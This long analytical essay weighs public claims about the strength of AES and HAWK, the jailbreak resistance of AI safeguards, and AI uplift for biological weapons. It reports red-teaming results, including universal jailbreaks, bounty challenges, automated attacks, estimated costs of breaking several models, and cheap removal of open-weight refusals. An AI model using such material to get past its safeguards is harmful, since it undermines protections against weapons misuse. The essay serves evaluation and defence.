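By itself, this figure is no more reliable than Rivest's, because it also assumes a particular method of attack. Cryptographers therefore keep looking for faster methods and publish what they find. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers usually attack versions with fewer rounds. The number of rounds they can break gives a rough idea of the remaining safety margin.

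Researchers now use AI models in this work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had improved the best attacks on weakened AES. They attacked a seven-round version of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the new attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than any that people had devised before.

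A thousandfold improvement is equivalent to shortening the key by only about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If somebody could search the keys of the full cipher a thousand times faster, the search would still take about 11 billion years, down from 11 trillion. The July attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and Anthropic wrote that the attack affected no system in use.

The same research found a much more serious attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate in a public process run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose methods that can resist quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack, which significantly weakened HAWK. The flaw was found at a good time, because no system in use depended on HAWK.

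Outsiders can check some of these results more easily than others. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running its code on a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because it speeds up an attack that is still too slow to run. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

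The claim that AES-128 is impractical to break has held within its stated limits. A number and an open invitation to attackers don't fully explain why, because Rivest offered both, along with a cash prize, and his claim failed. AES also benefits from researchers who keep testing how much of its security margin is left, so users should get some warning before it runs out. The GSMA's claim that an attack was "practically unlikely" was much weaker. It gave no price or date, and the association answered researchers partly by questioning their motives.

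Luck may also have played a part. HAWK went through a similar public process and did badly, and AES looks like a model of good practice partly because it survived. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut through all ten rounds of AES.

### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They added that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

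In the week before the announcement, on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. The companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that attack. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately.

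The NSA described the companies' discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They don't strictly contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, but neither helps a bank much in deciding whether to worry this year.

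The companies' reassurance has the same problem, because they don't name an algorithm or estimate how much computing power an attack would need. Nobody outside can therefore test their claim as Atkins and colleagues tested Rivest's. The Rupture Brief points out that even the owners of bitcoin can't tell whether the mathematics behind their signatures is affected. AES probably isn't, since the post-quantum standards that the companies recommend replace methods like RSA, in which part of the key is public. The companies haven't confirmed this inference.

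The word "immediate" also offers weak assurance, because someone who records an encrypted message today can keep it until an attack becomes practical. A password that expires next month is fairly safe from this, but a medical file or a diplomat's letter may still be sensitive by then.

The companies' actions are more informative than their wording. They have moved up the planned switch of their own systems to post-quantum encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems finishing sooner. Switching early is expensive, so they probably don't expect the weakness to stay theoretical for decades. The new schedule is consistent with a threat that is real but not yet urgent, which is roughly how the companies describe it.

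The government's agreement carries less weight because the companies consulted officials closely about "what to disclose and when", and Caputo and colleagues describe the two sides' statements on 5 December as coordinated. Officials wanted to avoid a panic, and the companies wanted to continue the research.

Others were less reassured. The day before the NSA's notice, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than faith in any one algorithm.

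The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, partly supports this kind of caution. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because engineers need time to assess it and make repairs. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because a mathematical discovery may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and a pause might only let an adversary find the weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

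The companies cite her in their statement, and she agrees with them about the danger of slowing down. But she also writes that cryptography owes much of its strength to open inquiry and independent review, and that confidence should rest on surviving scrutiny rather than on an absence of attacks. Secrecy may well be right while banks and hospitals are still replacing their encryption, but it prevents independent cryptographers from checking whether the threat is as distant as the companies say.

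The claim that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat is therefore **unresolved**. Outside experts cannot settle it without knowing which algorithms are affected and how much computing power an attack would take. The companies could publish both once most systems have moved to the new standards, but they have set a date only for moving their own systems.

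## Claims that a model's safeguards will stop misuse

Nobody can count the steps needed to get past an AI model's safeguards the way cryptographers can count the steps needed to break a cipher. AI companies instead pay people to attack their models, then report how long the attackers took.

When a company calls a model safeguarded, it usually means the model has several layers of protection. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read the user's messages and the model's answers and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. The company also searches past conversations for signs of misuse and may treat suspicious accounts more strictly. OpenAI describes the protections on its Astra model in roughly these terms, and Anthropic adds controls on who gets access.

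Companies also make claims about how much effort it takes to get past their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", which amounts to a claim that getting past them is impractical. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that testers of such a claim should report details including the kind of attacker they had in mind, which protections they left on, and how much time and money they could spend.

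Without those details, readers can learn very little from a claim, even if it is true. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can be much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor and still be easy to jailbreak. OpenAI also gives more useful figures from its own tests with hacking requests, in which Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

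### Three thousand hours of testing

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic announced a set of filters called constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had a model write many example conversations based on the list, and trained the filters on them.

The main claim was about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that "no red teamer found a universal jailbreak" in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, by their estimate. Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The full sentence limits the claim to jailbreaks that, on most of the questions, get about as much detail as an unfiltered model would give.

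Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a prize of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 of them took part. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate from usage logs was that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure was conservative. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, nobody got answers to more than six.

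Safeguards that let a model answer six out of ten forbidden questions could still be failing seriously. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues were thinking of a beginner, who needs help with nearly every step and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Their standard makes sense for that attacker, but less so for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step.

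The people in this test attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak attempts that it had generated automatically. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the model alone blocked 14% of them, and that the model with classifiers blocked 95.6%. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The rise in refusals could have been due to chance. The announcement distinguished the two versions, but a hurried reader could easily think that one system had both survived thousands of hours of human attack and barely increased refusals of ordinary requests.

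A block rate of 95.6% is also less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a separate 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.956ⁿ

which is 20% after five attempts and 59% after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since people tend to repeat variations on an idea that has already failed, and a single forbidden answer is a long way from a universal jailbreak. But the number of tries matters here just as it did for the rebuilt irises, and a company that watches accounts can limit it.

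### The public challenge

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get the model to answer all eight and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody got through Anthropic's challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline and decided that the other two didn't meet its criteria, but it paid all four a total of $55,000. It estimated that 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

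The earlier test may simply have been lucky. If people find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, the chance that they find none in 4,720 hours is

e^(−4720/3700) ≈ 28%

This calculation is rough because the two tests used different questions and probably different versions of the classifiers, and some people get more done in an hour than others. Still, thousands of hours without a success are only weak evidence that the next few thousand will also fail.

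Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack for two reasons. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. Both points are fair, although the first matters less for an attacker with enough training to judge the answers.

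The company did not overpromise, since its announcement warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". The claim about 3,000 hours **held within its stated limits**, because it described one test of one prototype and nobody has shown that the description was false. But it was a poor predictor of how long a similar system would last in public.

### How Anthropic changed its wording

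Anthropic later announced a new bounty programme that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. In January 2026 it presented a second generation of classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, and mentions one that someone found.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the new system, reports more failures than that. A new test of a first-generation system produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The table shows how later designs performed. A serious failure is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

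| System | Attack prompts | Serious failures | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but other experts found some |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None in 1,700 hours |

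The last column makes the progress look a little steadier than it was, because the standard changed. For the first two systems, a jailbreak counted if it got half the detail an unguarded model would give. For the other two, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no jailbreak got a similar level of detail to an unguarded model, which is harder for a jailbreak to achieve. The single failure in the last row is also weak evidence of improvement. At the first generation's failure rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced between three and four serious failures, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 12%. The test therefore doesn't prove that the final version is stronger, though it probably is.

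Over a month of real use, the final version of the filter refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds about 1% to the computing cost. This matters for safety because a company is more likely to leave a filter switched on if it is cheap and rarely blocks harmless requests.

By June 2026 Anthropic was writing that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and within three days the US government knew that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards against hacking. The government restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July.

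Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had added nothing, because weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got it to do. It also trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. Stricter safeguards mostly inconvenience people who were never going to misuse the model, and Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless programming work.

Claims of a successful jailbreak also need checking. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined another supposed jailbreak of Fable 5 and found that some of the outputs had not come from the model. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public.

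Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero, even if it completely defeats the safeguard. The scale is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. But outsiders can usually tell whether someone got past a safeguard, and they will find it much harder to check how much that helped an attacker.

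### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them, with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The institute also timed how long its experts took to get past the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. The earlier system had a weakness that was already public, while the testers had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but the two systems were chosen to illustrate the point, so the result isn't an average.

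More recent results don't show the time still rising at that rate. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems (*Updates on AISI's work*). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The chatbot was probably GPT-5.5, since OpenAI wrote in the same month that the institute had found a universal jailbreak of that model's hacking safeguards.

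How well a model is protected depends heavily on the subject. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's team of attackers, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies build some of their filters for a single subject, and biological weapons are a natural choice because the stakes are high and filtering them affects fewer legitimate users. The institute also found harmful requests that models answered without any jailbreak. A company may therefore be right to call a model heavily safeguarded against biological misuse, even though a user with a different harmful request meets almost no resistance.

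Protection varies just as much between developers. The institute found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on all four in July 2026 and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

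| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who puts in little thought. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and it deliberately left some kinds of attack out of the test. Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors' models.

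Safeguards outside the model can also matter a lot. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of hacking requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the whole system. The tests differed, but the classifiers around the model presumably stopped many requests that the model would have answered.

### Models that anyone can download

All these layers assume that the company runs the model on its own computers. Users of an open-weight model run it themselves, so the company doesn't see their conversations, and they can leave out the filters. UK AISI adds that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't fix copies that other people already have. A claim that safeguards will stop misuse of such a model is therefore **wrong when made**, unless the developer means only misuse by people who leave the safeguards in place.

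Some open-weight models offer little protection against misuse. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every subject tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have dealt with this known jailbreak before releasing the new model, so the model's openness doesn't explain the failure.

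Developers can also try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that a user could misuse. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training by the user). Someone with the right data may be able to train the missing knowledge back into the model.

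A more convincing test would remove the model's refusals and train it further in the dangerous subject, as an attacker could. If the model still gave little help, the developer could base its claim on what the model can do, and the claim wouldn't depend on users leaving the safeguards in place. The claim could still go out of date, because people may find better ways to train the model after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

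### Whether delay is enough

The claim that a model's safeguards cannot be broken was **wrong when made**, judging by every system the institute had tested by the end of 2025. Anthropic no longer suggests otherwise. The claim that a well-guarded model takes longer to break has **held within its stated limits**. It is true of the best-defended closed models, particularly on biological misuse, but it described Grok 4.5 poorly in July 2026.

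Supporters of safeguards reply that delaying attackers may be enough. An attacker who spends seven hours probing a model gives the company that long to notice, close the account and repair the weakness. UK AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't yet use it easily. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

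There is good reason to doubt that the delay lasts long enough. The seven hours were spent finding a jailbreak, and once somebody publishes it, everyone else can use it in minutes. The institute's 10-minute result came from a jailbreak that was already public. A company therefore has to learn about each one quickly. Researchers at another large company found the problem with Fable 5, but a criminal who found it would have kept quiet.

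The buffer also ends when a model without effective safeguards catches up. In 2026 UK AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If other dangerous abilities spread at a similar pace, even a perfect safeguard on the leading models would delay misuse by less than a year.

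Hardly anyone outside the companies can judge how well the monitoring works. Anthropic told Kovacs that a review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. That is somewhat reassuring, but a jailbreak that evades the classifiers might also evade the review. FAR.AI writes that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosives, but it doesn't say whether they had to get past any safeguards.

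The claim that delay and monitoring together are enough to stop misuse is unresolved. Companies could test it by leaving their monitoring on while outside experts attack a model, and publishing how many experts they caught before one succeeded.

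## Claims that a model gives little help with biological weapons

If a model gave no useful help to someone who wanted a biological weapon, it wouldn't matter much whether that person could get past its safeguards. Testing whether a model adds anything means comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so every trial measures a substitute, such as a written plan, answers to difficult questions or laboratory work on something safe. The volunteers have ranged from people with a philosophy background to biologists with PhDs.

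### The reassuring results of early 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4, then its best model, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology to work out how to create a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a research version with fewer guardrails. Graders marked the answers out of ten, and the table shows how much higher those with GPT-4 scored on average.

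| Group | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar result at about the same time in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. It asked 15 small teams to plan an attack, some with a model and some without. One of the two models slightly lowered the teams' scores and the other slightly raised them. The teams used the public versions, which sometimes refused to help, so the study partly tested the safeguards of the time.

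*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's comparison. If the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as RAND's would occur by chance 64% of the time. This does not mean there is a 64% probability that the models made no difference.

Whether a trial can detect an effect depends on how many people take part and how much their scores vary. Suppose that half of OpenAI's 50 biologists used GPT-4, and that their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two halves, would be

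2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points

and only a gain of more than about 1.1 points (1.96 standard errors) would count as significant. If GPT-4 really improved biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points, a trial of this size would miss the improvement about two times in three. The plausible range around the measured gain would run from slightly below zero to about 2 points.

On these assumptions, OpenAI had good evidence against a four-point gain and very little against a one-point gain. "At most mild" was a reasonable summary if two points out of ten counts as mild, but "no uplift" would not have been reasonable. With only 15 teams, RAND had even less chance of detecting a modest effect.

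### From "mild uplift" to "cannot rule it out"

Both trials tested models from 2023. By the middle of 2025 the two leading American laboratories were describing their newer models quite differently.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that novices wrote somewhat better plans for biological weapons with its model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would significantly help people who had a basic scientific education.

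Anthropic based the decision partly on a small trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without it, according to Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier trials. That figure is very uncertain because so few people took part, but a company can decide whether to add protections without knowing it precisely.

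In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute that month found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had run a human trial. OpenAI had already run its GPT-4 trial by then, so the comparison presumably covered only recent models.

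The High rating has since become more common. The TokenFeed article *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models to receive it.

"At most mild uplift" is a claim about a model that a trial can show to be wrong, whereas "we cannot rule it out" is a claim about what the company knows. Like the security warnings that Herley criticised, the second claim would not be shown to be wrong by any number of years without an attack. A company might make it whether it thinks a model has a 2% or a 60% chance of being dangerous.

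The cautious wording is still better if the company is unsure, because a mistaken reassurance could contribute to an epidemic, whereas unnecessary filters annoy biologists and cost the company some business.

### How the thresholds work in 2026

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a laboratory has said it will add protections. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

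In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but it applied the corresponding protections. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September and is less consistent. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In later sections, it says that this is difficult to establish with full confidence and that the model "may cross" the threshold.

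Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also from 2026, goes further than either, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic was explaining to customers why it still blocked many of their biology questions, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. Alarming claims therefore need as much checking as the reassuring ones that companies had a reason to make in 2024.

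Anthropic has always said that its models do not reach CB-2, but with decreasing confidence. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The definition of CB-2 also changed. In April it covered any model able to "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic conceded that a very literal reading would include Mythos Preview and many other models because they make people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September the definition required a model to be able to substitute for the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

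The revision makes sense, because a threshold that any good research tool crosses is useless for making decisions. Anthropic also announced the change in advance. But its statements in April and September that a model "does not pass" CB-2 don't mean quite the same thing. Read literally, the April wording would make what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5 in June close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold.

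### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All the trials described so far measured written plans. Someone with a good plan still has to carry it out, and many biologists believe that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025 in the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial the largest and longest of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

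The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so there was no sign that the models helped people finish.

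The models seemed to help people get further. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who gives up early is missing from every later step, so one early difference can show up many times. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

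One of the simpler tasks gave a clearer result. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). But the team tested four tasks this way, and the chance of at least one result that strong by luck is about 10%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, success would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting this increase. The trial could still rule out a very large benefit. If the true completion rate for novices with models were 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million.

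The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain anything, and did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was harder in others, because a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might ask other people for help.

A more skilled user might also have got more out of the models. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But on the simpler task, participants who used the models more did no better. The models often gave wrong technical details, which a novice can't easily recognise. By the end, participants with models thought them less useful than they had at the start, while those without were more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than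 any single model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The team also registered its main measure before the participants started work, so it could not have chosen one afterwards to suit the results.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

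| Forecasters | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

Parry and colleagues point out that the virologists forecast worst despite knowing the work best. That is true of the percentages they predicted, but they expected models to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the forecasters as a whole expected it to more than double. The virologists greatly overestimated how easy beginners would find the laboratory work, which was their main mistake, and were less wrong about the models. With only 17 virologists, this could be partly luck.

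The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. This is a sensible response to a trial that tested one kind of person with one generation of models.

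The forecasters expected little change from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found 25% with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%. They had just overestimated the models of 2025 by a factor of five, and may have overcorrected.

### Why novices did so much better at a computer

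Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts without models attempted four of the eight problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

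The two trials differed most in the work participants did, and the models were much better at helping novices answer questions about experiments than at helping them carry experiments out. Better models don't explain the difference from Active Site's result, because both trials took place around the middle of 2025 and participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues even left the normal safeguards on, although 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

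In the computer trial, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices. A few participants also found that some of the questions were available online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using one set early. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. The novices must sometimes have ignored good advice or asked the wrong question. This suggests that novices could gain more as they learn to use models, even if the models don't improve.

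Test scores therefore give a poor estimate of what a beginner can do at a laboratory bench. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's organisers for METR, a group that tests AI models, notes that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialities. Yet o3 was one of the models that did not help more of Active Site's novices finish their laboratory tasks. Companies used to cite models' low scores on such tests as evidence of safety. They can't do so now that models outscore the experts, but high scores don't prove that a model is dangerous.

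*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. A single case can show that self-taught people sometimes succeed, but not how often, and this one involved explosives rather than biology.

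Active Site's results still give their argument some support. Five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet, so the lack of hands-on training didn't stop everybody. More people than expected also succeeded at the simpler task, which specialists had thought would be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. The trial is evidence that the models of 2025 didn't do much to remove the practical barrier, but it is weaker evidence that the barrier is high.

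### Help for trained biologists

Beginners may be the wrong people to test. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will arrive first. Someone who already has laboratory skills can use a model for whatever else they lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The review predicts that specialists will mostly gain speed and breadth in their own field, while experts from neighbouring fields could fill gaps in their knowledge.

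There were signs of this in OpenAI's 2024 trial, where the biologists gained more than the students on both measures, though neither gain was significant. Anthropic's later trials with PhD-level biologists found larger effects. In 2025, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with the internet alone. In 2026, biologists using Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference.

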